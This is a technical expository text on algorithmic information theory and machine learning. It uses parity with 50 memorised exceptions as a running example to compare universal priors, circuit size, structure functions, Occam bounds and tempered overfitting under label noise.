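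For example, suppose one expert has weight 1/1,024 and gives probability 0.9 to each of the 100 labels that actually occur. Its loss is 15.2 bits. A second expert has the remaining weight and always answers 50–50, so its loss is 100 bits. The mixture's loss is 25.2 bits, so its regret against the better expert is 10 bits, the maximum under the bound. Most of this regret comes from the first 12 labels. By then the better expert has more than half of the updated weight, and the mixture soon makes nearly the same predictions as that expert.

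The sequence prior is a mixture of this kind, with every program as an expert. Hutter states the dominance property as M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν))ν(x), so M's loss exceeds that of a computable predictor ν by at most K(ν) bits. If parity has a 100-bit program, M's total loss over all 1,048,576 rows of parity's truth table is at most about 100 bits. Each time M gives the correct label a probability of one half or less, it adds at least one bit to its loss, so this can happen at most about 100 times.

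The derivation assumes nothing about where x came from. Guarantees in statistical learning theory usually require training and test examples to be independent draws from the same distribution, whereas this inequality holds for each individual sequence, even if an adversary chose it. *From SLT to AIT* uses the example of a classifier trained on pictures of animals outdoors and then given pictures taken indoors. If a short program labels both kinds correctly, the bound applies to the whole series of labels, however the pictures were selected.

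However, this bound applies only to the total, so all of the allowed loss could fall on the first indoor pictures, after thousands of correct answers outdoors. And if every program predicts badly, a small regret against the best of them doesn't guarantee good predictions.

### Why some preference is unavoidable

A learner that tries to avoid choosing weights by treating all functions, rather than all programs, as equally likely learns nothing about unseen inputs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show this by counting functions in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. For functions from n inputs to k possible outputs, m observations leave k^(n − m) candidates, and at any unseen input each output occurs in exactly the same number of them. After seeing 100,000 labels of parity on 20 bits, the learner still has 2⁹⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ candidates, half of which give 1 on the next unseen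 input and half 0. Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems.

Their small example uses arithmetic modulo 19, in which numbers wrap around after 18. An unknown function f* takes a number from 0 to 18 and returns another. The learner sees that f*(4) = 4, f*(8) = 8 and f*(11) = 11, and has to guess f*(0). There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit, about 288 quintillion, and each of the 19 possible answers belongs to 19¹⁵ of them. Most people would guess f₁(x) = x, which gives 0. But the function

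f₂(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

also fits, because the added product is zero at all three observed points, and it gives f₂(0) = 9.

Class size alone doesn't favor f₁ over f₂, because both belong to equally small classes. The standard argument for f₁ is that there are only 361 linear functions modulo 19, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and a small class is less likely to contain a function that fits the data by accident. But the polynomials that begin x³ − 4x² and have any linear and constant terms also form a class of 361, which includes f₂. That class looks contrived, since its leading terms come from a formula built around the three observations, but the theorem about small classes applies to it equally. Preferring a low degree isn't a general solution either, because some functions that are easy to program, such as rounding x down to a multiple of 10, have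 no simple polynomial form.

Past experience can't supply the missing preference on its own. Even if a learner has seen the complete answers to many earlier problems, the same count applies to the next one, and every function remains equally possible. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with evolution. If each creature in a population computes a function drawn uniformly at random, and only those that give the right answers survive three days of tests, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day. Selection helps only if some functions were more common than others in the original population.

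### Simplicity relative to a machine

The universal prior supplies such a preference, but it depends on the choice of machine. Given a universal machine U, we can build another machine V that computes f, the earlier example of parity with 50 exceptions, if its program starts with 0, and runs the rest of the program on U if it starts with 1. V is also universal, and its prior gives f a probability of at least one half. Every program for U is one bit longer on V, so V's regret bound is at most one bit worse than U's against any predictor, and far better against f. The regret bound therefore gives no reason to prefer U.

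The choice of machine still affects predictions. Suppose the labels follow plain parity and the inputs arrive in random order. A learner using V predicts correctly until one of the 50 inputs appears, which happens after about 20,000 others on average. It then predicts the wrong label with near certainty. If parity takes 100 bits to describe on U, the learner's log loss on this one mistake is about 100 bits.

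*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) makes the same point with a string of zeros. In an ordinary programming language, printing zeros forever takes less code than printing ten zeros and then ones. In a "gruesome" language with different basic operations, the reverse is true, so a prior based on that language predicts a one after ten zeros. "Gruesome" refers to Nelson Goodman's 1955 puzzle about the word "grue", which applies to things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue".

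Sterkenburg (2026) takes the objection further in *Solomonoff Induction*. Every probability distribution corresponds to a code, so every predictor favours outcomes that are simple in some code. Saying that a learner prefers simplicity is therefore uninformative unless we specify the code. The invariance theorem is of limited help, because it applies to two machines fixed in advance, as the data grow longer. If we fix the data first and then choose the machines, the ratio between the probabilities they assign to the data can be anything.

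Sterkenburg also questions whether simplicity is what makes the universal prior work, since the regret proof uses only dominance. If we replace the fair coin with a biased one, a program's weight no longer depends only on its length, yet the universal machines still generate the same class of priors. A prior from that class can be read as a preference for short programs or as a plain mixture over all the experts, and the regret guarantee is the same under both readings.

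Defenders of the prior reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate. When a computable distribution generates the data, the predictions of different universal priors converge with probability one. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, accept that for a short sequence one can find a machine that predicts any chosen continuation. They suggest putting prior knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the data so that the sequence is never short.

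Other proposals try to pick out a good machine or avoid picking one. Requiring a machine to have a short interpreter on some reference machine only moves the choice to the reference machine, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) observes. Averaging over all universal machines doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) proves that such an average is itself a universal prior, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine. The problem is worse for agents that act as well as predict. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky or adversarial choice of machine can make an idealised agent built on the prior misbehave drastically.

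### Giving the machine what we already know

Ebtekar and colleagues accept that simplicity is not absolute and ask instead which predictors someone could produce. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but a person with an internet connection can get it with one short command. No short command will get next year's sports results, even though they may take up less space. Ebtekar and colleagues call everything available to a learner its information vantage point, and they prefer predictors that a short program can produce from it.

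Formally, the universal machine U has a second tape, an oracle q, which holds all existing information, such as a snapshot of the web. A program can look up anything on this tape. If q contains an interpreter for a programming language, a program that uses that language needs only enough extra bits to point to the interpreter. The sequence prior for this machine is M^q.

Now let a rival predictor have code p, and let I(p : x) be the number of bits by which access to p would shorten the description of the data x for a learner that already has q. The main theorem says that

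loss of M^q − loss of the rival ≤ I(p : x) + c,

where c depends only on U. To see why, suppose the universal predictor could read p as well as q. It could then simulate the rival, so its loss would exceed the rival's by at most a constant. The actual M^q lacks p, and by definition the most it loses from this is I(p : x).

The older bound counts the rival's whole code, including parts unrelated to the data. If the code contains a billion random bits used as a seed, that bound allows a regret of about a billion bits, while I(p : x) will almost certainly be small. A rival that has memorised the 50 exceptions to parity has an advantage on data that include them, and the theorem limits that advantage to the information its list gives about the data.

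A second theorem limits how such an advantage can arise. If someone generates p from q and random bits using a new procedure of r bits, then I(p : x) is on average at most about r. Searching through random predictors is therefore not a reliable way to find one that already contains the answers.

In the modulo-19 example, a learner can easily have a program that settles on f₁ after seeing only f*(4) = 4. To settle on f₂ that early, its program would need to contain information equivalent to the other two observations. The preference for f₁ now depends on what the learner already has, and a learner whose oracle already singled out f₂ would have a different preference. By the same reasoning, machine V is a reasonable choice if its list of 50 exceptions was already in q, and a bad one otherwise.

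Rathmanner and Hutter suggested putting existing knowledge at the start of the sequence, which differs from putting it in the oracle. After a long enough run of zeros in the sequence, the prior gives another zero a probability close to 1. If the run is in the oracle instead, the probability of a one stays above a fixed minimum, because the learner competes with experts judged only on what comes next.

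The reply leaves open the choice of reference machine U, and the constant c depends on it. Ebtekar and colleagues propose agreeing on a machine for which the interpreters in their proofs are short, and argue that the exact choice then matters little. This is reasonable for machines people actually use, but Leike's remark about reference machines still applies. The theorem also shows only that no accessible rival will predict much better than M^q, not that M^q will predict well.

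To measure a trained model this way, we also have to choose what the oracle q contains. If q contains the training set, f has a short description, because a short program can compute parity and look up the exceptions in the stored labels. Otherwise the program has to include the list of exceptions. A description length relative to an oracle therefore means little unless we say what the oracle contains.

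The guarantee also covers only log loss, where a predictor can hedge by giving intermediate probabilities. If it must predict 0 or 1 each time and the score is the number of mistakes, an adversary can make each bit the opposite of the prediction. The predictor is then always wrong, while either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time. This doesn't contradict the limit of 100 mistakes on parity, because no program can compute the adversary's sequence when the predictor is M^q.

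### What a computable learner can keep

No computer can run M exactly, and Hilary Putnam gave an argument in 1963 that no computable substitute can match it. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit at every step. But a program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, so some expert predicts the sequence perfectly, and the predictor's regret grows without limit.

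One can approximate M's predictions by running ever more programs for ever longer. The approximations converge to them, but can rise and fall along the way, and no procedure can determine when they are close. Neth argues that this undermines the defence based on convergence, because nobody can use the exact priors, which do converge with more data, and computable approximations to them need not converge with one another. Sterkenburg adds that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M for some choice of machine and limits, so the advice to approximate M rules out very little.

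*From SLT to AIT* gives a computable version of the universal prior that keeps part of the guarantee. It considers only programs of a fixed length and stops any that exceed a set amount of time or memory. The dominance argument still works, so for every predictor that fits within those limits, the expected total loss is at most that predictor's loss plus its description length. The guarantee no longer covers short programs that run too slowly. Changing the machine adds the length of an interpreter to the description length, and the programs may also need somewhat more time and memory.

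Even this learner needs far more computation than any real computer can do, because it must run every program of the chosen length. The parallel search that Ebtekar and colleagues describe divides its time among programs as Levin's search does, so it needs about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, times as much computation as a 100-bit expert to compete with that expert.

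## What a memorised exception costs under each measure

Computing parity on 20 bits takes 76 gates, or a program that we again suppose is 100 bits long. A description of f must also specify where its 50 randomly chosen exceptions are.

### Bits and prior weight

The simplest list writes out each exceptional input in 20 bits, for a total of 1,000. This wastes space, because the same 50 inputs can appear in 50! different orders, and every order describes the same function. A better code numbers all the possible sets of 50 inputs and sends only the number of the right one, which takes

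log₂ (2²⁰ choose 50) ≈ 786 bits,

or 15.7 bits per exception. Decoding is easy. If the exceptions in increasing order are a₁, a₂, …, a₅₀, the set's number is (a₁ choose 1) + (a₂ choose 2) + … + (a₅₀ choose 50). A short program finds the largest a₅₀ whose term fits, subtracts that term, and goes on to a₄₉. The description must also state that there are 50 exceptions, which takes about a dozen bits more.

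For most sets of exceptions, no code is much shorter than the list. There are fewer than 2⁷⁷⁶ programs shorter than 776 bits, but about 2⁷⁸⁶ sets of exceptions, each of which gives a different function when combined with parity. So fewer than one in 800 of these functions can have a program more than ten bits shorter than the list alone. The exceptions take up nearly nine-tenths of f's shortest description, although they are only 0.005% of its inputs.

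Ross Quinlan and Ronald Rivest used this kind of count in 1989 to choose between decision trees, which classify an example by a sequence of simple tests. Their code describes a tree and then its exceptions among n training examples. The number of exceptions, k, takes log₂(b + 1) bits, where b is the largest possible value of k, and their positions take log₂ (n choose k) bits. An extra branch is worth adding only if it saves more bits on exceptions than it takes to describe.

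By the coding theorem, the universal prior gives f about 2⁻⁷⁸⁶ times the weight of parity, or roughly 10⁻²³⁷, up to a constant factor. Exceptions as a class are far more probable, since the programs that state parity, the number 50 and any list of 50 exceptions together have about 2⁻¹² of parity's weight. The weight of f is so small because about 2⁷⁸⁶ functions share that total. If a learner uses the sequence prior to predict every row of f's truth table, the bound on its total log loss is about 900 bits, compared with about 100 for parity.

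### Gates

A circuit can recognise one exceptional input by checking that all 20 bits have the right values. Each check takes 19 AND gates, and all checks share 20 NOT gates that supply the negated input bits. Fifty checks use 950 AND gates, 49 OR gates combine their results, and four more gates flip parity's answer if any check succeeds. The total is 1,023 gates, more than 13 times as many as parity needs.

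Much of this work is duplicated, and we can reduce the duplication by splitting the input into five blocks of four bits. For each block, 24 gates can identify which of the 16 possible patterns is present, so all five blocks take 120. Each exception then needs only four AND gates to combine its five patterns, and the whole list takes 389 gates, not counting the four that combine it with parity. For longer lists, two blocks of ten bits work better, with the exceptions grouped by their first block. A list of k exceptions then takes at most k + 3,283 gates.

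Counting also gives a lower bound on circuit size. If circuits that differ only in how their gates are numbered count as one, there are fewer than 110¹⁸⁰/90!, or about 2⁷⁶², circuits with 20 inputs and 90 gates. So at most about one in 16 million sets of 50 exceptions has such a circuit.

| Exceptions | Bits | Bits per exception | Gates that nearly every list needs | Gates that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
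| 1 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 |
| 50 | 786 | 15.7 | 90 | 389 |
| 1,000 | 11,470 | 11.5 | 990 | 4,259 |
| 104,858 (10% of inputs) | 492,000 | 4.7 | 30,000 | 108,141 |

The number of gates or bits per exception falls as exceptions become more common. But when the list is very short and the inputs are long, the total number of gates barely depends on how many exceptions there are. Red'kin proved in 2004 that for n-bit inputs, a list of between two and roughly log₂ n exceptions takes about 2n gates in the worst case. Input bits that match one another in every exception form a group, and k exceptions give at most 2ᵏ groups. The circuit uses about two gates per input bit to check that each group is uniform, and then needs to check only one bit from each group. A third exception can therefore add almost no gates, while a program still needs another n bits for it.

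### Sparse and partial tables

Alexander Chashkin proved a general bound in 2006, which Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) state in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*. Let B = log₂ (N choose k) be the number of bits needed to pick out k of N inputs. Then a circuit can recognise those k inputs with at most

(1 + o(1)) B/log₂ B + O(n)

gates, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as B grows. We divide by log₂ B because each gate can carry about that many bits of the list. For 50 exceptions, B/log₂ B is 82, plus some multiple of 20 for reading the input. This is only a rough guide at such a small size, but for large lists it means that bits and gates measure nearly the same thing.

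The theorem also covers partial tables, which specify the output for only some inputs and let the circuit do anything on the rest. Andreev (2005), in *The optimal sequence compression*, traces earlier extensions of Lupanov's count for full tables. In 1965 Nechiporuk showed that the worst case for a table specifying m rows is about m/log₂ m, provided that m is nearly as large as N. In 1969 Sholomov extended this to much smaller m, requiring only m ≥ n(log₂ n)^(1+δ) for some positive δ, as stated in Bowen (2010), *Minimal Circuits for Very Incompletely Specified Boolean Functions*. Andreev removed the restriction on m in 1989, but his bound has an added term of order log N.

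In Chashkin's proof, the circuit first shortens the input by computing the parities of randomly chosen subsets of its bits. The shortened strings are just long enough that few of the specified inputs collide. The circuit then looks up the answer for the shortened string, and a small extra circuit corrects the collisions. A learner's description that has to be right only on the training set can be shortened in the same way. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) proves a corresponding result for programs.

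A circuit that may make some errors needs fewer gates. Pippenger (1977), in *Information Theory and the Complexity of Boolean Functions*, considers tables in which a fraction d of the rows is unspecified and a fraction p of the others contain a 1. If the circuit may be wrong on a fraction e of the specified rows, its size is

(1 − d)[H(p) − H(e)]

times that of a circuit for an arbitrary full table, where H is the binary entropy. Suppose 10% of all inputs are exceptions and the circuit has to get them all right. The factor is then H(0.1) = 0.469, which is also the ratio of the 492,000 bits in the table above to the 1,048,576 bits of a full truth table. If the circuit may be wrong on 5% of inputs, the factor falls to 0.183. Storing a fixed half of the exceptions and ignoring the others would also leave 5% errors, but the factor would be 0.286. The cheaper circuit can make its errors wherever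 they save the most gates, including on inputs that follow the rule.

Bowen proves that the saving extends to much sparser tables. For arbitrary labels on m specified rows, allowing a fraction e of errors multiplies the number of gates needed by 1 − H(e).

### When a list is cheaper than a rule

Exceptions with a simple pattern take little to describe under all three measures. If they are the 50 smallest inputs, a program needs only the comparison x < 50, which might add 20 bits and so divide the prior weight by about a million. A circuit can make the same comparison with 19 gates, fewer than it needs to recognise most single exceptions.

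The measures disagree when a pattern has a short program that takes many steps to run. For example, let the exceptions be the inputs whose hash begins with z zeros. A hash function scrambles its input into an output that looks random, so about 2^(20 − z) inputs qualify. Suppose the hash function takes 3,000 bits to program and 100,000 gates to compute, which are realistic orders of magnitude.

A program can contain either the hash function or a list of the exceptions. The list reaches 3,000 bits at about 220 exceptions, and beyond that the hash function is shorter. The break-even point is much higher for a circuit. A list of k exceptions takes at most k + 3,283 gates, so it is smaller than the hash circuit up to about 96,700 exceptions, or 9% of all inputs.

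For every z from 4 to 12, the number of exceptions falls between the two break-even points. At z = 4 there are about 65,500 exceptions. The program that computes the hash is 3,000 bits long, while one that lists the exceptions would be about 354,000 bits. But the circuit for the list has fewer than 69,000 gates, while the hash circuit has 100,000. The hash circuit is therefore not the smallest, even if nobody knows which circuit is. The universal prior agrees with program size, because the 3,000-bit program alone contributes a weight of 2⁻³⁰⁰⁰.

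For 20-bit inputs, the selector circuit described earlier can compute any function with about 394,000 gates. A complete lookup table is therefore smaller than the circuit for any rule that needs more gates, however regular the rule is. This advantage disappears quickly as inputs get longer. With 40-bit inputs and z = 12, there would be about 268 million exceptions to list, while the hash circuit would be hardly any larger than before.

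These break-even points affect what a learner infers from examples. A learner that looks for the smallest circuit that fits will choose one that memorises the labels whenever that is smaller than one that computes the rule. Pinon and colleagues use this in their lower bounds. For parity, when the number of examples is well below n, some circuit fits them all with too few gates to read every input bit. Parity changes whenever a single bit changes, so a circuit that ignores even one bit is right on exactly half of the inputs. A learner that looks for the shortest program needs a number of examples that doesn't grow with n.

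### Charging for time

Time-bounded measures change the break-even point in the hash example. Kt moves it only slightly, because it adds just the logarithm of the running time. If the hash takes 100,000 steps, Kt adds about 17 bits more than it would for a program that looks up its answers, so the break-even point stays near 220 exceptions.

KT counts every step of a single query, which brings the hash program's total to about 103,000. A sorted list takes 20 bits per exception, and a program can search it in a few hundred steps. The list therefore has the lower total up to about 5,100 exceptions, or somewhat more if it uses a compact code that still allows quick searching.

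Schmidhuber's speed prior has about the same break-even point as program size, but it penalises arbitrary exceptions more heavily than the universal prior does. Each extra bit of program divides the weight by four instead of two, so 50 exceptions multiply the weight by about 2⁻¹⁵⁷² instead of 2⁻⁷⁸⁶.

### Separating the rule from the exceptions

So far we have known in advance that f consists of parity and a list. Its shortest program doesn't show this, because it is a string of about 900 bits with no marker between the two parts. Since the string can't be compressed further, the code for the rule looks as random as the list. We can rewrite the program as a two-part code, but many different divisions give nearly the same total, including one that counts all 900 bits as the model and leaves none for the data.

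In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed a way to look at all the divisions together. A model of a string x is a finite set S that contains x. Describing x takes K(S) bits for the set and log₂ |S| bits to say which member x is. The structure function gives the size of the smallest suitable set for each limit α on the complexity of the model:

h(α) = min { log₂ |S| : x is in S and K(S) ≤ α }.

Let x be the truth table of f. When α is too small to specify parity, the best model may be little better than the set of all truth tables, so h is around a million. At about 112 bits, we can specify the set of all functions that differ from parity on exactly 50 inputs, and h drops to 786. It then falls by one for each bit added to α. For example, ten more bits can specify the first ten bits of the index that identifies the exceptions, which leaves a set about a thousandth of the size. At about 900 bits, the model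 is the set containing only x, and h is zero.

The total α + h(α) can't fall below K(x) by more than a constant. A model that reaches this minimum is a sufficient statistic, and the simplest such model is the minimal sufficient statistic. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) points out that the set containing only x is sufficient but generally not minimal. For f, the natural candidate for the minimal sufficient statistic is the 112-bit model, with the rule as structure and the 786-bit list as randomness.

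The curve also shows whether the exceptions have a pattern. If they were the first 50 inputs in numerical order, it would not fall by only one per bit after 112 bits. A further 20 bits or so would specify f completely, and h would drop from 786 to zero. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, measure this with the randomness deficiency,

δ(x | S) = log₂ |S| − K(x | S),

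which is the number of bits saved by using whatever special properties x has within S. It is close to zero for random exceptions and more than 700 for the first 50 inputs. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, up to terms logarithmic in the length of x, the model with the shortest two-part description at each level of complexity also has the smallest deficiency. Minimising the total length therefore also finds the model for which x is most typical.

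Sophistication expresses the same idea as a single number. *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes the original definition, which is the size of the part of a minimal description that specifies the string's structure. A random string has high complexity but low sophistication, because it has no structure to describe. *Meaningful Information* identifies sophistication with the minimal sufficient statistic when the models are programs that halt on every input.

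The definition has to allow some overhead c, since a two-part description is usually a few bits longer than the shortest program. Suppose the 112-bit model of f gives a two-part description 15 bits longer than the shortest program. If c = 10, the model doesn't qualify and the sophistication of f could be as high as 900, but if c = 20, the sophistication is at most 112. *m-sophistication* (2010) notes this instability and describes a variant called coarse sophistication, which adds the overhead to the score instead of fixing a limit in advance.

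*An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (2022) explains that the structure function, like K, is uncomputable but has computable upper bounds that eventually reach it. The randomness deficiency of the best model is harder to approximate. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no algorithm can approach it steadily from above or below, so a search may find the best model without ever establishing how well it fits.

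Some strings have no simple model that fits well. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that every shape of curve occurs for some string, within the obvious limits, including curves that reach the minimum total only when the model contains nearly all the information. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, call such strings non-stochastic and regard whether they occur in the real world as a philosophical question. Random sampling from a simple distribution almost never produces one, because the probability that the deficiency exceeds c bits is at most 2⁻ᶜ. Random exceptions to a simple rule are therefore unlikely to make a string non-stochastic.

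A more serious problem for trained models is that these definitions can count a rule as randomness. Suppose the rule needs 10,000 bits instead of 100, but runs quickly. A short program, perhaps a few hundred bits long, can generate the set of all functions that 10,000-bit programs can compute within a trillion steps, each combined with every possible list of 50 exceptions. Picking out one member of this set takes about 10,786 more bits, so the total is nearly the same as if the model had specified the rule. The minimal sufficient statistic can then be this very general set, which contains no information about the particular rule. The same construction works for any rule with a reasonable running time.

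Vereshchagin and Shen acknowledge that the theory's models are "quite far from practice", and discuss restricting which sets may serve as models. If we allow only sets that consist of one function and all its variants with k exceptions, the model must again contain the rule, and f divides into parity and a list of exceptions. But this separation depends on which models we allow. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make the choice explicit by fixing a reference model and counting as memorised only the information about the data that the reference lacks. For f, with parity as the reference, that information is the 786-bit list.

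## What is proved about generalisation, with and without wrong labels

A learner is given only some of a function's outputs and must predict the rest. Description length matters because a short hypothesis is unlikely to fit many examples by chance. A theorem called the Occam bound makes this precise.

### The Occam bound

Suppose a learner draws m training examples independently from some distribution, and every label is correct. A hypothesis with an error rate above ε gets a random example right with probability below 1 − ε, so it fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ. In a prefix-free code, at most 2ᴸ hypotheses have descriptions of L bits or fewer. The probability that any bad hypothesis among them fits the data is therefore at most 2ᴸ(1 − ε)ᵐ. Since (1 − ε)ᵐ is at most e^(−εm), this probability is no more than δ once

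m ≥ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε.

Given that many examples, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis of up to L bits that fits the data has an error rate of at most ε. A learner that picks the shortest fitting hypothesis never picks one longer than the true rule, so L can be the length of the true rule even if nobody knows that length. For parity on 20 bits with a 100-bit program, about 7,400 examples are enough for an error rate of 1% with 99% confidence. If the learner describes hypotheses as lists of gates, parity takes 1,140 bits and the bound rises to about 79,500 examples.

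The proof uses only one property of the code, the Kraft inequality. The bound therefore holds for programs, circuits, networks with weights of limited precision, and any prior, if L is set to −log₂ of the prior probability. The choice among these usually has little effect on the bound. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that replacing a class of hypotheses with one a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to L. If one code describes every rule in at most C times as many bits as another, switching to it multiplies the description-length term in the bound by at most C.

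The Occam bound covers only new examples from the training distribution, whereas a regret bound holds for any sequence of data. Two codes can give similar guarantees on that distribution and still select rules that disagree outside it. Yang and colleagues study language models that solve a problem by breaking it into nested subproblems. A model given all the preceding work may learn to copy an earlier value that always equalled the answer in training. This shortcut can be simpler to describe than the real rule, and it passes every test drawn from the training distribution, but it fails when the surrounding text changes. A model given only the current subproblem can't learn this shortcut.

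### How many examples programs save

A larger L doesn't prove that a learner needs more examples, because the Occam bound is only an upper limit. Pinon and colleagues compare how many examples two learners actually need. One chooses the shortest program that fits the data, and the other chooses the circuit with the shortest description. The gain from using programs is the largest ratio between these two numbers over all input distributions and all functions whose program isn't too long.

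Without a time limit, the gain is at least of order 2ⁿ/n for a function that has a short program but no small circuit that computes it, even approximately. Small circuits can fit any labels on a small enough training set. Until the number of examples reaches a constant fraction of 2ⁿ/n, some circuit too small to approximate the function fits them all, and the learner chooses such a circuit.

If programs must finish in polynomial time, the gain is still at least nearly linear in n: it grows at least as fast as n^(1−γ) for every positive γ. The proof uses the earlier argument about parity. The true gain for parity could be larger. For 1,000 input bits, a list of parity's 3,996 gates takes about 105,000 bits, so the Occam bound gives about 7 million examples at a 1% error rate, compared with the same 7,400 as before for programs.

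Whether the gain for polynomial-time programs can grow clearly faster than n is tied to the open problems about circuit lower bounds and P versus NP described earlier. Pinon and colleagues show that if some function computable in exponential time needs circuits of exponential size, then for any chosen γ, the gain grows at least as fast as n^(1+γ) under a suitable polynomial time limit. Researchers who study whether algorithms need randomness often make the same assumption, so there is some reason to expect a large gain, but no proof.

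The guarantee for circuits also holds for programs, which need at most a constant factor more examples, because a program can contain a circuit and a routine to evaluate it. Pinon and colleagues' results also cover simple neural networks that use each weight only once. The proofs don't extend to convolutional and recurrent networks, which reuse weights much as a program reuses the steps in a loop. The comparison ignores the computation needed to find the shortest program or circuit, which is the larger obstacle for programs.

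### Wrong labels in the training set

Now suppose the true rule is plain parity, but 50 of the labels in a training set of 10,000 different inputs are wrong. An interpolator, a function that fits every training label, has to give the wrong answer on those 50 inputs. It could contain the 786-bit list that picks them out from all 1,048,576 inputs, but fitting the training set requires less than that. The function only has to separate the 50 from the other 9,950 training inputs, and there are about 2⁴⁵⁰ ways to choose 50 inputs from 10,000.

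A program can't just store the number of the right choice in 450 bits, because the numbering refers to a list of training inputs that the program doesn't have. Manoj and Srebro solve this with random flip patterns. A pattern marks each of the million possible inputs independently with probability k/m, where k is the number of wrong labels and m is the number of examples. Here that is 0.5%. The program computes parity and flips the answer on marked inputs. The probability that a random pattern marks all 50 wrongly labelled inputs and none of the other 9,950 is

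(k/m)ᵏ(1 − k/m)^(m−k) = 2^(−mH(k/m)) ≈ 2⁻⁴⁵⁴,

where H is the binary entropy. In a table with many more than 2⁴⁵⁴ random patterns, at least one will probably fit, and its row number takes about 454 bits. The extra four bits arise because a random pattern doesn't always mark exactly 50 of the training inputs.

The program also needs the table. Manoj and Srebro show that if the row numbers are about 19 bits longer, some table has a fitting row for every possible training set of this kind. A short program can go through all tables in a fixed order and use the first one with this property. The total for the exceptions is

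mH(k/m) + 3 log₂ m + log₂ n + a constant,

or about 498 bits plus the length of the search program. In such a small example, the search program might use up the 290 or so bits saved. With longer inputs the saving is clear. For 40-bit inputs the exact list takes 1,786 bits, while the flip pattern takes only one bit more than before.

The program that uses the pattern is shorter but less accurate. The pattern also marks about 0.5% of the inputs outside the training set, so the program gives the wrong answer on roughly 5,200 of them. A program with the exact list gets all of those right.

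### Tempered overfitting

The construction shows only that a short interpolator exists, and the shortest one might be a different kind of function. Manoj and Srebro prove that the shortest one behaves the same way if each label is wrong independently with probability p. Fitting the labels takes about mH(p) bits of information about the errors. The shortest program is barely longer than the rule plus those bits, so it can hold almost no information about which inputs were in the training set. If it broke the rule more or less often on new inputs than on training inputs, someone could use it to guess which inputs it was trained on. The program must therefore break the rule at nearly the same rate on both, which is about a fraction p of new inputs.

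If the labels in the test set are also wrong with probability p, the program disagrees with a test label when exactly one of the two is flipped. Its measured error rate is then

2p(1 − p).

The errors may also depend on the inputs in some arbitrary way. In that case the Occam argument gives a weaker guarantee. Without the approximation by e^(−εm), it limits the error rate to about 1 − 2^(−L/m). For a long training set, L/m approaches H(p), so the limit is

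1 − 2^(−H(p)).

This error rate stays below 50% whenever p does, so the learner still does better than guessing. Researchers call this tempered overfitting. In benign overfitting, the error approaches the best possible, and in catastrophic overfitting, the predictions become no better than guessing.

| Limiting error rate on noisy test labels | p = 0.5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| True rule, with all wrong labels left unfitted | 0.5% | 10% |
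| Shortest program that fits every label, independent errors | 0.995% | 18% |
| Shortest program that fits every label, arbitrary errors (upper bound) | 3.1% | 27.8% |

These are limits for large training sets. With 10,000 examples and a 100-bit rule, the theorem for independent errors allows a deviation of about two percentage points times an unspecified constant, which is more than the 0.995% it predicts.

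Overfitting can also be harmless. Manoj and Srebro consider a case where some inputs always follow a rule and the rest have partly random labels. If 80% of inputs follow the rule and the other 20% have coin-flip labels, no predictor can have an error rate below 10%, and the shortest interpolator reaches this minimum. It memorises the coin flips in its training data, but any predictor would be wrong on half of the new inputs with coin-flip labels. Manoj and Srebro don't know whether any pattern of label errors can raise the shortest interpolator's error rate above 2p(1 − p).

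### Small networks and random networks

Searching through all tables of flip patterns would take far too long, since there are about 2 to the power 2⁴⁹³ of them here, so Manoj and Srebro's proof doesn't cover learners that look for the smallest network or the fastest program. Harel and colleagues replace the search with an efficient way of generating patterns that a 14-layer network can carry out. Their networks have weights of 0 or 1, and each neuron outputs 1 if its weighted input exceeds a threshold. Memorising k wrong labels among m takes log₂ (m choose k) weights, plus terms that matter less as m grows. In the running example the leading term is 450 weights, but one of the lesser terms is of the order of n² log₂ m, which is 5,300.

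Among networks with a fixed number of layers, the one that fits the data with the fewest weights provably has the same limiting error rates as the shortest program that fits the data. The limiting rate is 2p(1 − p) when label errors are independent and at most 1 − 2^(−H(p)) when they are arbitrary.

The same formulas hold for a learner that chooses every weight at random, without looking for a small network, and keeps the result only if it fits every training label. In the formulas, −log₂ of the probability that a random network fits the data replaces L. Each neuron has a scaling factor that can be 0, which switches the neuron off whatever its incoming weights are. The probability therefore need not be tiny in a large network with many more weights than examples, and the additional error depends on the number of neurons, which can be far smaller than the number of weights. In the universal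 prior, the unused bits of a long random program play the same part as the incoming weights of a switched-off neuron.

The parity example does not meet some of the theorems' conditions. For uniformly drawn inputs, the number of examples must be well above n² log₂ n and well below 2^(n/2). The upper limit prevents the same input from appearing twice with different labels. For 20-bit inputs the limits are about 1,700 and 1,024, so no training set can meet both. For 100-bit inputs they are about 66,000 and 10¹⁵. The networks also need at least 16 layers, and the randomly chosen ones have layers wider than m^(3/4).

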